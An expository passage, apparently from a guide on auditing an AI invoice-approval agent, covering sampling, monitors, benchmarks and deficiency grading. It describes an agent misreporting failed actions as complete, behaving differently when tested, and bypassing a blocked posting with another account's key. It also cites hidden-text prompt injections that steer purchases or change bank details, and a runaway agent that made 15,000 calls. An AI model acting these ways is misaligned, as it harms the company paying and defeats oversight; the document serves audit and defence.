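The auditor would find nothing in almost 99 out of 100 such samples. The sample would need more than 13,000 invoices to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20.

The method is working as intended. A test with a tolerable rate of 5% is supposed to distinguish a control that mostly works from one that often fails, and a control with 20 breaches in 96,000 mostly works. The 20 may still matter, for example if one was an invoice for two million euros that the agent should never have approved. An auditor who needs to find individual breaches has to search for them instead of relying on this test.

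It is less obvious that 5% is the right tolerable rate for an agent. If an approved invoice averages 1,800 euros, 4,800 invoices with deviations would total 8.6 million euros. The PCAOB points out that misstatements are usually less frequent than deviations, since an invoice that nobody properly approved may still be correct. Auditors also accepted 5% when clerks processed the same number of invoices. However, a second clerk and a fixed matching rule checked the first clerk's work, while the agent does all three jobs. The case for a lower rate is strongest where no independent control would catch the agent's errors.

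### Errors that share a cause

The formula assumes that each item provides separate evidence, which may not hold if the auditor selects invoices in groups. Suppose the agent processes invoices in batches of six, and the auditor picks ten whole batches because their logs are easier to retrieve. If a faulty scan or a wrongly loaded price list affects a whole batch, its six results partly repeat the same evidence.

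Statisticians measure this with a correlation between items in the same group. At 0, one invoice's result says nothing about the others, and at 1, all six pass or fail together. With *n* items in groups of *m* and a correlation of ρ, the sample carries about as much information as this many independent items:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 invoices provide only as much information as 60 / 3.5, or about 17, independent ones. If the auditor finds no deviations, the true deviation rate could still be as high as about 16%, instead of 5%. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and an auditor will seldom have enough known errors to estimate the real correlation.

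Auditors can handle clustered errors by drawing invoices individually at random from the whole year's list. Sixty invoices chosen this way support the usual conclusion about the year's deviation rate. They don't support the same conclusion about next year, because a new supplier layout or model update could cause a cluster of errors that this year didn't have.

Clusters of errors are probably more common with agents than with clerks. KPMG warns that a single flaw in a shared model can instantly affect every agent that uses it. If a supplier redesigns its invoice in October, the agent might read the wrong column on all 140 invoices that follow. A random sample of 60 from the year would include any of them only about 8% of the time.

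If the sample does include one, the auditor shouldn't treat it as isolated. The FRC allows auditors to treat a deviation as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare" circumstances and after additional work. It also suggests that when deviations share a feature, auditors may identify every item with that feature and extend their procedures to those items. Here that means checking everything the agent approved from this supplier since October.

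### Sampling by version and by risk

Three versions of the agent approved invoices during the year. ISA (UK) 330 requires auditors to consider each control separately if the company used substantially different controls at different times. A change of model or matching instructions seems substantial, because either could alter which invoices the agent approves.

Suppose the auditor spreads 60 items evenly over the three versions and finds no deviations. Each version has only 20 clean items, so its own deviation rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. The table assumes a steady flow of invoices through the year.

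| Version | In use | Approvals | Possible deviations after 20 clean items | Possible deviations after 59 clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 January to 11 May | 34,500 | 4,800 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 12 May to 20 September | 34,700 | 4,800 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 21 September to 31 December | 26,800 | 3,700 | 1,300 |

It's unlikely that all three versions are that bad, because the 60 clean items together still support a limit of about 5% for the whole year. But one poor version could go undetected alongside two good ones. Testing 59 approvals from each version, or 177 in all, can support the 5% limit for each version separately. An auditor who needs only the year-end opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) could test 59 from version 3, provided that version had run long enough.

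Timing matters for the same reason. Auditors often test controls in the summer and then do less work to cover the rest of the year. The PCAOB accepts that asking staff about changes may sometimes be enough for the remaining months if the risk is low. Asking wouldn't be enough after a new model went live in September, because the summer sample contains no approvals by version 3. The auditor needs a new sample.

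Dividing invoices by risk can make a sample much more likely to include an error. Suppose 6,000 of the approved invoices are poor scans, and the agent wrongly approves 3% of them, or 180. It also wrongly approves 0.05% of the other 90,000, or 45. A random sample of 59 from all 96,000 invoices has about a 13% chance of containing an error, while a random sample of 59 from the poor scans has about an 83% chance.

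The auditor can project the result only to the group it came from. If 2 of the 59 scans are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate for scans is 3.4%. That estimate does not apply to the other 90,000 invoices, which need their own sample.

Testing every group separately can also require too many items. Three versions and four types of invoice make twelve groups, and 59 items from each would be 708. Most auditors would have to combine some groups or accept a higher tolerable rate for the safer ones. The method also depends on knowing when one version ends and the next begins. If the vendor updated the model in July without notice, "version 2" is two agents, and its 59 items are split between them.

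### Testing every transaction

Auditors can test specific items, a representative sample, or every item in a population, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). The notice reports that some auditors increasingly use software to test every item, mostly in areas such as revenue, inventory and journal entries.

For the invoice agent, a program could compare all 96,000 approvals with the 5,000-euro limit. If 20 approvals exceeded it, the program would find all 20, whereas the sample of 60 would almost certainly contain none. Once the data is ready, checking more invoices adds little work, although people still have to investigate what the program flags. Choosing which rules the program checks is part of the search for actions outside the mandate.

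Testing every transaction removes sampling risk, the risk that the sample differs from the population. But the PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. A program that uses the agent's record can't detect an amount the agent misread or judge whether two descriptions refer to the same goods, so the auditor still needs to check a sample of original documents.

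A clean result may also be weaker evidence about the control than it seems. The PCAOB doesn't let auditors infer that a control worked just because their tests of the accounts found no misstatements. Suppose no supplier's bank details changed in March. Every approval that month would satisfy the bank-details condition, even if the agent had stopped checking it. To find out whether the check works, someone has to give the agent an invoice that should fail it.

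### Running the same invoice several times

Because a single rerun of an agent isn't conclusive, the consultancy ERMProtect suggests running a scenario 30 to 100 times and looking at the distribution of results. If all 30 runs give the right decision, the sample-size formula gives an upper limit of about 9.5% on the error rate for that scenario, at 95% confidence. With 100 correct runs, the limit falls to about 3%.

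Repeated runs are most useful when a transaction is close to a rule's threshold. Suppose the agent should pass an invoice to a person if it is more than 2% above its order, and one invoice is 2.1% above. If the agent approves that invoice in 7 of 50 runs, the rule is failing about one time in seven in this case, and a single run would probably have missed the problem.

Running one invoice 100 times tells an auditor less about an agent's accuracy than running 100 different invoices, because an agent that misunderstands a contract may make the same wrong decision every time. The formula for grouped items also applies to repeated runs. If an auditor runs 20 different invoices five times each and the correlation between runs of the same invoice is 0.8, the 100 runs provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. It's better to add invoices than to repeat them, unless the auditor is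 specifically testing consistency.

Reruns also have to recreate the original conditions. For a June approval, the auditor needs version 2 of the agent and the orders, deliveries and supplier list as they stood in June. If the vendor has withdrawn the model by the time of the audit, the auditor can learn how the current version treats the invoice, but not how reliably version 2 would have treated it.

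### Using a fixed test set

The 400 invoices for comparing an old model with a new one are a fixed test set. KPMG recommends testing expected and unusual cases and comparing the results with known-good baselines. COSO lists test populations as a way to check accuracy and completeness and to stress-test unusual cases.

Every version processes the same set of invoices, so a difference in the invoices can't explain a change in the results. The set can also include situations that are rare in real work, such as a bank account that changed the day before payment.

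A large sample can still include too few of the cases that matter most. If only 12 of the 400 invoices have changed bank details and the agent catches all 12, it could still miss up to about 22% of such changes, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, the company would need to test 59 invoices with changed bank details, with none missed.

Test sets become less useful as people reuse them, because developers may adjust the prompt until the agent passes the invoices in the set without improving it on others. The auditor can keep some cases secret and replace part of the set each year, while leaving enough unchanged to compare versions of the agent.

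A model may also behave differently when a transaction looks like a test. An invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" for 5,000.01 euros is easier to recognize as a test than a copy of a real invoice with one detail changed, especially if the copy arrives through the normal mailbox in a test system. The auditor can also compare the test results with a sample of live approvals of the same kind. If the agent handles 99% of the test invoices correctly but only 94% of the live ones, the auditor should give the live sample more weight and investigate the gap.

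### Matching the method to the question

The invented company's auditor would probably need several of these methods. The sample sizes below use 95% confidence and a 5% tolerable rate where those apply.

| Method | Question it answers | Size in the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| One passing and one failing case | Does a limit in the accounting system work as configured? | 2 cases for each limit |
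| Random sample of the year | Is the agent's overall deviation rate acceptably low? | 59 approvals |
| Sample from each version | Was each version reliable enough while it was in use? | 177 approvals |
| Sample from a risky group | How often does the agent wrongly approve poor scans? | 59 scans |
| Rules applied to every transaction | Which approvals break a condition that the data can show? | All 96,000 approvals |
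| Repeated runs | Does the agent decide the same invoice consistently? | 59 runs of each chosen invoice |
| Fixed test set | Did a change make the agent better or worse on known cases? | 400 invoices for each version, including at least 59 with changed bank details |

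## Looking for actions outside the mandate

Ordinary audit evidence can usually show that an agent exceeded its mandate if the breach affected an amount, a date, a supplier or a bank account. It is much less useful when the agent did something its mandate allows, but for a reason the company would never have accepted. A random sample of 60 approvals would almost certainly miss 20 breaches among 96,000, so the auditor has to search for them. How to search depends on which records would reveal the breach.

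### Four kinds of breach

| Breach | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken limit | The agent approves an invoice for 7,000 euros | One record, the invoice |
| Split purchase | Three invoices of 4,800 euros from one supplier pay for a single purchase | Several records, added together |
| Another route | The agent posts an invoice for 7,000 euros through another program's account | A record that neither the agent nor its team can change |
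| Wrong reason | The ordering agent picks the dearest of three quotes because of an instruction hidden in it | Perhaps nothing |

If the accounting system refuses the 7,000-euro invoice, an agent that can run its own programs might find a scheduled job's key and use it to post the invoice under that job's account. A search of the agent's own approvals would miss this invoice. Auditors who trace every paid invoice above 5,000 euros to an employee's approval would find that this one has none, whichever account posted it.

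Zhao points out that even a good independent record can't rule out actions that bypassed every recorded path. If the ordering agent accepted a supplier's terms by email, for example, the ledger would contain no trace of it until an invoice arrived.

The hardest breaches to find are those where the mandate allows the action but not the reason for it. For example, an ordering agent might have three quotes for painting an office, at 4,100, 4,300 and 4,800 euros. The most expensive quote contains white text on a white background telling any AI system to prefer this supplier, and the agent does. Its mandate allows orders up to 5,000 euros and doesn't require the cheapest, so all later records are in order, but the company has paid 700 euros too much. The auditor can extract all the text from suppliers' files, compare it with what a person sees on the page, and rerun the choice without the hidden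 text. If the agent's reason came from the model rather than the file, there may be no evidence to find. An agent that deliberately concealed its actions would be even harder to catch, which is another reason to use records the agent can't write to.

*Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, by Eftsure, a company that sells payment checks, describes a costlier version. Text in an invoice's notes field leads an agent to change the supplier's bank details, which it has permission to do, and the company gets no warning until the real supplier asks for its money. The case is hypothetical, but the analyst's script in the invented company has the same weakness because it updates bank details from suppliers' emails.

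### Adding up a split purchase

Suppose the warehouse needs racking that costs 14,400 euros. The purchasing system has three orders of 4,800 euros each, dated 3, 4 and 6 November, and the supplier delivers and bills each separately. Every invoice is below 5,000 euros, matches its order exactly and comes from a listed supplier with unchanged bank details. The agent approves all three, and a rule that checks invoices one at a time would pass them too.

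The mandate limits each invoice, so the agent complied with its wording. But if the company's purchasing policy counts related orders as one purchase and requires a person to approve any purchase above 5,000 euros, the racking needed an approval that nobody gave. If the company had no such policy, the auditor would report a gap in the mandate instead of a breach.

To find split purchases, the auditor would:

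1. Take every invoice the agent approved, with its supplier, bank account, date, amount and order number.
2. Group the invoices by supplier, merging suppliers that share a bank account.
3. For each invoice, add up everything the supplier billed in the 14 days from that date. Calendar months would separate an invoice of 30 November from one of 2 December.
4. Keep the groups that total more than 5,000 euros.
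5. Set aside groups that a contract explains, such as weekly cleaning.
6. For the rest, compare who requested the goods, what they were, where they went and which quote they came from.

The racking appears at step 4, because the three amounts of 4,800 add up to 14,400. At step 6, the auditor finds one quote for the whole 14,400, which confirms that the three amounts were for a single purchase.

Step 4 will also return many innocent groups. It might return 5,200 groups, of which contracts explain 4,900 and only seven are split purchases. The auditor could shorten the list by looking only at invoices between 4,500 and 5,000 euros, but would then miss the same racking if it were billed as five invoices of 2,880 euros.

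A quick count of invoices by amount can show whether purchases are often kept just under the agent's approval limit. Invoices usually become rarer as amounts rise. If the limit is 5,000 euros and the agent approved 1,900 invoices between 4,000 and 4,500 euros but 2,700 between 4,500 and 5,000, this is probably happening.

The auditor also needs to know who divided the purchase. If an employee made three requests, the employee committed the breach. If the employee asked for all the racking at once and the ordering agent placed three orders, the ordering agent exceeded its authority. The invoice agent did not cause the split in either case.

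### Running rules over every transaction

For most of the mandate, the auditor can write one rule per condition and run it over all 96,000 approvals. Wherever possible, the rules should use records the agent didn't write.

| Condition | Rule | Record to use | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 euros or less | Flag any higher amount before tax | Amounts read again from suppliers' files | A split purchase |
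| Within 2% | Recalculate the difference from the order and the delivery | Orders and delivery records | A match to the wrong order for a similar amount |
| Listed supplier | Check that the supplier was on the list that day | History of the supplier list | A fake supplier that someone added to the list |
| Bank details unchanged | Compare the account paid with the one used for the previous payment | Bank statements | A wrong account that the company has paid before |

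The mandate lacks a limit on the total invoiced for each order, and one is worth adding. If the helmet supplier sends two invoices for 4,060 euros with different numbers, each matches the 4,000-euro order within 2%. The auditor finds the duplicate by adding up all invoices for each order and flagging any total more than 2% above the order.

In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) tested how well rules find defects at invented Brazilian companies, each with a full year of invoices, journal entries and tax filings. In each of 30 companies, they planted one defect that a program could always find in principle and one that required judgment, such as private spending among the business expenses. A set of fixed rules found 28 of the 30 defects of the first kind and made 11 false findings. It found none of the second kind, because it had no rules for them.

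In a later test on 60 companies, which the researchers call exploratory, an AI agent searched for defects alongside the rules. It added 9 true findings and 123 false ones. The same model was more useful when it only transcribed scanned pages and the rules did the checking. Counting expected fines and the time spent on false findings, that arrangement cost less than the rules plus the agent in 54 companies and more in none.

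Rules can also fail without warning. When the researchers printed delivery dates with the name of the month, the rules couldn't parse the dates and missed all 15 defects that depended on them, while an agent found all 15. An auditor should therefore count the invoices that each rule couldn't parse and treat them as untested, not clean.

### Comparing events with the expected process

Process mining compares the actual order of events with the expected order. The auditor collects events from the purchasing, warehouse, mail and accounting systems, each with an invoice or order number, a time and the account responsible. A program arranges the events for each invoice into a sequence and compares it with the expected one, which here is order, delivery, invoice, match, approval, posting and payment.

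The results for the 96,000 approvals might look like this.

| Sequence | Invoices | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 93,800 | Normal processing |
| Several attempts to match before approval | 1,500 | The agent tried different orders until one fitted |
| Order created after the invoice arrived | 420 | Someone wrote the order to fit the invoice |
| Posting before approval | 260 | The posting bypassed approval, or two clocks disagree |
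| No match | 20 | The agent skipped the check |

The method finds the 420 late orders, which a rule about amounts would pass because each invoice matches its order perfectly. The match proves nothing if someone copied the order from the invoice. Some of these orders will be urgent repairs with late paperwork, so the auditor would look first at those the ordering agent created after reading the supplier's email.

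The 260 early postings may be harmless. If the harness's clock runs two minutes ahead of the accounting system's, the harness records a 10:00 approval as 10:02, and a posting at 10:01 appears to come before it. The auditor can check a few of the postings against another system's clock before investigating all 260.

Missing events are a more serious problem, because a sequence can appear to follow the rules if the log omits a failed attempt. The auditor should draw the expected process from the agent's mandate. Some programs instead learn it from the company's own data, and if the agent had skipped a check since January, such a program would treat skipping it as normal.

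### Statistical outliers

Outlier detection looks for unusual transactions without a rule for each kind of breach. The auditor chooses several measures, such as the amount compared with the supplier's usual bill, the time of day, the number of attempts to match and the number of tool calls. A program works out how rare each value is, combines the results into one score for each transaction, and lists the highest-scoring transactions for review. An invoice for 4,900 euros from a glove supplier that normally bills about 1,000 would score highly, and so would an approval that took 40 tool calls instead of the usual six.

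*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) has some of the best measurements of methods for checking agents. It covers 72 methods, including rules, outlier detectors and language models. In one part, the methods had to distinguish failed runs from successful ones after the runs had finished. The score is the probability that a method rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

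| Type of work | Runs | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 376 | 0.319 to 0.850 |
| Customer service | 660 | 0.490 to 0.665 |

ECOD, an outlier detector that wasn't designed for agents, scored 0.765 on the coding runs. In customer service, where the agent looks up records and applies a policy, even the best method was only moderately better than guessing. Invoice processing is probably closer to customer service than to coding.

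Run length also explained part of the success on coding, because failed runs tended to be shorter. Information about how each step depended on earlier ones seemed to raise the score by 0.147 over a basic model of run length, but the gain disappeared against a more flexible one. An auditor considering an elaborate monitor should ask how much better it does than counting steps.

These scores measure failure rather than breaches. An agent can complete its task by breaking a rule, and an agent that rightly refuses to pay may appear to have failed. Outlier methods also miss breaches that look ordinary. For example, a racking invoice for 4,800 euros isn't unusual, and if the agent misreads every invoice from a supplier in the same way, the error becomes that supplier's normal pattern.

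### Models that read agents' logs

A language model can look for breaches that are hard to capture in a rule, such as an invoice for garden furniture charged to warehouse maintenance. The auditor gives it the mandate, the original documents and the log entries, leaving out the agent's explanations. The auditor then asks which condition the agent breached, if any, and which record proves it. A person checks the cited record, because the model's flag is not itself evidence of a breach.

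In another part of CatchBench, eleven language models read the records of 126 failed runs and tried to name the step that contained the decisive mistake. The best, GPT-5.5, was right in 45% of the runs, compared with 12% for random guessing and 21% for the best method without a language model. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, were right in 45% to 50%. All of these models were told that the run had failed, whereas an auditor's model would first have to find the few bad approvals among 96,000, in logs that may be incomplete or altered.

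Catching a problem during a run is harder still. Zhao and colleagues set a score of 0.70 as the level for a useful warning, and no method reached it on the customer-service runs, even when given the entire run. Speed matters in payables because money leaves the company every week. Nian and colleagues suggest measuring the time between a violation and its detection. If a monitor flags a bad approval the same afternoon, treasury can hold the payment. If the flag comes a month later, the company has to ask the supplier for its money back.

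### Why most alerts are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts when breaches are rare. Suppose 20 of the 96,000 approvals breach the mandate, and a monitor catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of proper approvals:

- True alerts: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False alerts: 95,980 × 0.01 ≈ 960

The auditor gets about 978 alerts, of which fewer than 2% are real breaches. At ten minutes each, checking them takes 163 hours. The monitor is still far better than chance, since 978 invoices picked at random would contain 0.2 breaches on average. But an auditor who has rejected 50 false alerts in a row may not look closely at the next one.

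| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 18 | 960 | 1.8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 18 | 96 | 16% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 96 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%, used only on 6,000 risky invoices that contain 15 of the breaches | 13.5 | 60 | 18% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than most people expect. The monitor in the third row misses half the breaches, but its alerts are five times as likely to be true as those in the first row. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed breach could do. When checking changed bank details, the company should probably accept more false alerts to avoid missing breaches. Limiting the monitor to risky invoices works about as well as cutting its false alarms tenfold, but it leaves five breaches among the invoices that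 are not monitored.

The auditor can check the monitor's 90% catch rate by planting breaches, as with the clerks, but in a test copy of the data. If the monitor catches 27 of 30, the estimate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%. The planted breaches should include split purchases and late orders as well as broken limits, because a monitor may catch every broken limit but miss the other kinds.

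### How agents have behaved in trials

Trials on bookkeeping and other business tasks give some idea of which errors to expect, but models change quickly, so each result needs a date. Penrose, a New York research company, ran an early trial, AccountingBench, in 2025. Agents closed the books month by month for a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and Penrose compared the balances with those of a human accountant. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Errors then accumulated over the year until balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before properly interpreting the source data, and then had difficulty correcting them.

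Those models are now well out of date, but the pattern is still a warning to auditors. An agent that works from its own earlier entries can turn a small mistake in January into a large one by December, so a clean test early in the year is weak evidence that the entries will be right at the end of it. The invoice agent is less exposed to this problem because it compares each invoice with order and delivery records that it didn't write.

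*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) presents a broader test. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting suppliers' bills, set in ten invented companies. Nine models each tried every task eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria overall and 58.6% on data entry.

Consistency was much worse. In eight attempts at each task, the best-scoring model completed 21.5% of the tasks perfectly at least once, but no model completed more than 2.6% perfectly every time. These tasks are harder than matching an invoice because each requires about seven or eight files on average, and newer models have since appeared. The results also don't measure whether agents obey a mandate, but they suggest that many breaches will be plain mistakes, as when an agent chooses the wrong order and so approves an invoice that fails the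 2% condition.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested conduct more directly, running 19 models three times each on 41 tasks in simulated business systems on 22 and 23 October 2026. Each task contained something that could lead an agent to act wrongly, such as a customer's false claim to a refund. Software between the agent and the systems recorded and blocked every change the agent attempted. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation.

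| Violation | Runs | Possible equivalent in payables |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about an action or a record | 290 | The agent reports a posting that the system refused |
| Following planted text | 266 | The agent accepts a supplier's word that the work is done |
| Sending sensitive data to the wrong people | 249 | The agent quotes one supplier's prices to another |
| Unsupported promise | 93 | The agent promises a payment date |
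| Action that a policy forbids | 13 | The agent approves an invoice above its limit |
| Refusing a proper request | 7 | The agent rejects a valid invoice |

The small number of forbidden actions is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how often agents exceed a mandate, because only some of the tasks tempted the agent to break a policy and almost all 13 cases came from one task about deleting records. The 40% doesn't apply to ordinary invoices either, because most of them contain no trap. The frequency of false claims matters more for an audit. Agents often reported a change as complete after receiving a message that it had failed, so an auditor should check an agent's account of its own work against the ledger.

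Agents were also easy to mislead about facts. In one task, the support system listed a customer's ticket as solved, but planted chat messages said that staff had reopened it. The agent reported the ticket as open in 47 of 57 runs. The ordering agent in the invented company takes a similar risk when it records a repair as complete because the contractor emailed to say it was.

Agents with the same overall score can perform very differently on particular tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both committed violations in 22% of their runs. But on refunds and order support, Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of 18 runs and Astra in none. On confidential fields and planted documents, Opus 5.5 committed violations in 3 of 36 runs and Astra in 12. A company therefore needs to test an agent on the kind of work the agent will do there.

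*AGIBenchmark* (2026) contains a task that would suit the invoice agent well, in which an agent has to match six invoices with orders and deliveries and post only those that match fully. In one version, the warehouse lowers a delivery count during the task because some units were rejected, so an invoice that matched no longer does. The auditor could copy this in a test system by cutting the helmet delivery from 200 to 180 after the agent has opened the invoice. The goods are then worth 3,600 euros, and an agent that still approves 4,060 is using old information.

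### Incidents in live finance processes

Detailed public accounts of agents going wrong in live finance work seem to be rare. Their rarity is only weak evidence that little goes wrong, because most finance departments in KPMG's survey didn't track where their use of AI failed.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case reported in September 2026, which it attributes to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's security business. An unnamed global financial-services provider let an agent read and write to internal billing databases to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to fix the record instead of stopping or asking a person. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under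 an hour, ran up about 50,000 dollars in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

This breach resembles the split purchase. The calls cost about three dollars each on average, so a check of single calls would probably have found nothing wrong. A limit on the number of calls or on spending per hour would have stopped the agent within minutes. The invoice agent's mandate has no such limit, and the auditor could recommend one.

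Attacks through hidden text are better documented in software development than in finance. Eftsure cites a July 2026 report that a hidden comment in a code review request could take over an agent in Microsoft's Azure DevOps and make it act with the reviewer's access. An invoice agent also reads files from outsiders and acts with the company's authority, so auditors have good reason to test for the same weakness before a finance department reports a case.

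## Evaluating exceptions and reporting them

A sample or a search gives the auditor a list of deviations but doesn't show how serious they are. One wrong approval may be a slip that a later check would catch, or the first sign of a fault that affected thousands of invoices. The auditor has to find out which it is, grade the weakness that caused it and report it to the right people.

### The three grades in US practice

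The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation, because internal control provides reasonable, not absolute, assurance. If the deviations show that the control is ineffective, the company has a deficiency, and the auditor must assess how severe it is.

| Grade | Meaning | Who hears about it in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control doesn't allow staff to prevent misstatements or detect them in time | Management |
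| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting | Management and the audit committee |
| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent a material misstatement or detect it in time | Management and the audit committee, before the auditor's report comes out |

The grade depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. The auditor doesn't have to express the likelihood as a percentage. The possible size depends on the value of the transactions exposed, including those the company expects in future periods. Because the grade reflects what could happen, a company can have a material weakness in a year when its accounts are correct.

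If a material weakness exists at year-end, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The auditor isn't required to search for less severe deficiencies, so shouldn't issue a report saying that the audit found none.

The international standard, ISA 265, has two grades, deficiency and significant deficiency. Auditors report significant deficiencies in writing to those who oversee the company. The AICPA's standard for unlisted US companies adds a third grade, material weakness. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Examples of Circumstances That May Be Deficiencies, Significant Deficiencies, or Material Weaknesses* lists inadequate documentation of internal control, so the lack of a written mandate for an agent could be a deficiency even if the agent made no errors.

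### Why one agent error can matter more than one clerk's error

An agent applies the same configuration to every invoice, so if it misses one changed bank account it may miss them all, while a clerk who overlooks one may well notice the next. Uniqus Consultech recommends considering the whole population and period exposed, and evaluating exceptions together when they share a model, data source or configuration.

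Some agent errors are still isolated. To check, the auditor can run the same invoice 50 times in a test system. If the agent gets it wrong every time, the configuration or the data is probably at fault. If it gets it wrong once, the cause may be the model's normal variation. An error caused by normal variation has no clear starting date, so the auditor has to consider the whole period the version was in use.

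COSO lists likely root causes, including configuration errors, data retrieval problems, prompt design, poor data, and model changes that bypassed change control or came from a vendor. An auditor who knows the cause can work out which other approvals to check.

### Six weeks of altered bank details

The figures in this case are invented. In mid-November, the auditor tests 59 approvals by version 3 of the invoice agent. One of them, dated 14 October, was for a 2,300-euro invoice from a supplier whose bank account had changed since the last payment. The agent should have passed the invoice to a clerk.

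Looking for the cause of the deviation is a better use of the auditor's time than testing more approvals. One deviation in 59 is too many to support a tolerable rate of 5%, so the auditor would have to test 34 more approvals to reach the required 93. There is about a 72% chance that all 34 would be clean, in which case the auditor would accept the control without learning that the agent had made the same mistake 139 more times.

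The auditor reruns the invoice with the records as they stood on 14 October, and version 3 approves it in all 50 runs. In the agent log, the field for the account last paid is blank. IT had reset the permissions of the agent's account when it installed version 3 on 21 September, and left out access to past payments. The agent treated the blank field as "no change", whereas version 2 would have passed the invoice to a clerk. The tests before the change had not included a blank field.

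IT restored the permission on 2 November while fixing something else. Nobody had noticed that invoices reaching the clerks because of new suppliers or changed bank details had fallen from about 38 a week to 15.

The auditor searches the whole year's log for blank fields and compares their dates with the history of the account's permissions. Both show a fault lasting from 21 September to 1 November, when the agent approved about 11,000 invoices. The log can't show which suppliers' bank accounts had changed, so the auditor uses bank statements to compare each payment with the previous one to the same supplier. The auditor then contacts the suppliers whose bank accounts changed, using contact details from before the change.

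| Approvals from 21 September to 1 November | Invoices | Euros |
|---|---|---|
| All approvals without a working check | 11,000 | 19,800,000 |
| Bank account had changed | 140 | 252,000 |
| Supplier confirmed the new account | 133 | 228,300 |
| Supplier didn't recognize the new account | 4 | 17,200 |
| Supplier didn't reply | 3 | 6,500 |

The four payments went to a fraudster. The ledger shows those invoices as settled, but the company probably still owes the suppliers 17,200 euros, so its recorded debts and losses are both too low by that amount. The grade of the deficiency should also reflect the 19.8 million euros of payments that the fault left without a working check.

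### Whether a later control would have caught it

A compensating control limits the damage when another control fails. In one of COSO's examples, an AI process failed to record a monthly expense after a supplier switched to quarterly billing. The month-end comparison of actual and expected figures caught the omission, which still delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the next month.

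The invented company has two possible compensating controls. One is the bank's payee check, which compares the supplier's name with the account holder's and warns of a mismatch. The auditor obtains the bank's results for the 140 payments and finds warnings on nine, including three of the four fraudulent ones. The fourth fraudulent payment went to an account in a name almost identical to the supplier's. The treasury employee released all nine payments with the rest of the batch. The auditor can't count the payee check as a compensating control because nobody at the company acted on the warnings.

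Accounts payable also compares its ledger with monthly statements from its 60 largest suppliers, who account for 80% of the value the agent approves. Staff investigate any difference above 10,000 euros. The auditor repeats October's comparison and finds that staff did it properly.

This control would miss all four fraudulent payments, but the PCAOB requires a compensating control only to be precise enough to catch a misstatement that could be material. Suppose the auditor considers 2 million euros material. The comparison could miss at most 60 × 10,000 = 600,000 euros at the large suppliers. To reach 2 million, fraudsters would also have had to divert 1.4 million of the roughly 4 million euros that the agent approved for smaller suppliers in those six weeks, which seems remote. If the fault had lasted all year, 1.4 million would have been only about 4% of the payments to smaller suppliers,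 and the decision would have been much harder.

The auditor also has to consider deficiencies together when they affect the same account. The analyst's script updated bank details from suppliers' emails, the agent didn't check for changes, and treasury ignored the bank's warnings. In combination, these allowed anyone who sent a convincing email to redirect a payment, so the auditor grades the three together as a significant deficiency.

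| Facts | Likely grade |
|---|---|
| Treasury stops every mismatched payment and calls the supplier, and the statement comparison works | Deficiency |
| Treasury ignores the warnings, but the statement comparison works | Significant deficiency |
| Treasury ignores the warnings, and nobody compares the statements | Material weakness |

Restoring the permission didn't remove the cause, because version 3 would still approve an invoice if the field were empty again. On 1 December, the company adds a fixed rule to the accounting system that blocks payments to a changed account until an employee has confirmed the change with the supplier. The auditor tests the rule with one payment it should allow and one it should block, and checks that nobody has changed the rule since.

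If the new rule works, the weakness no longer exists on 31 December, the date that matters for the US opinion on ICFR. A month is probably long enough to test a fixed rule, though perhaps not a new version of an agent. The auditor still has to report the significant deficiency to the audit committee. For the audit of the accounts, the auditor can't rely on the agent's bank-details check during the six weeks, but the search of all 11,000 approvals provides direct evidence about those payments.

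### When evidence is missing

If the auditor can't test an item in a sample, it ordinarily counts as a deviation, but Zhao would call a claim about it undecidable. Both can be right, because an approval may count against the control even when nobody knows whether the agent broke its mandate.

Auditors can resolve some gaps in the evidence by assuming the worst. If the three suppliers who didn't reply also turned out to be fraud victims, the total loss would be 23,700 euros, or about 1% of the material amount. The missing replies therefore don't limit the conclusion about the accounts.

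A lost log is harder to deal with. Suppose the company deleted the agent's log for March, when the agent approved about 8,200 invoices worth 14.7 million euros. The auditor can check those invoices against the suppliers' files, orders, deliveries and bank statements. If the records agree, the auditor has good evidence that the accounts are right, but can't rely on the agent's controls for March without knowing whether it checked the bank details or how many orders it tried before finding a match.

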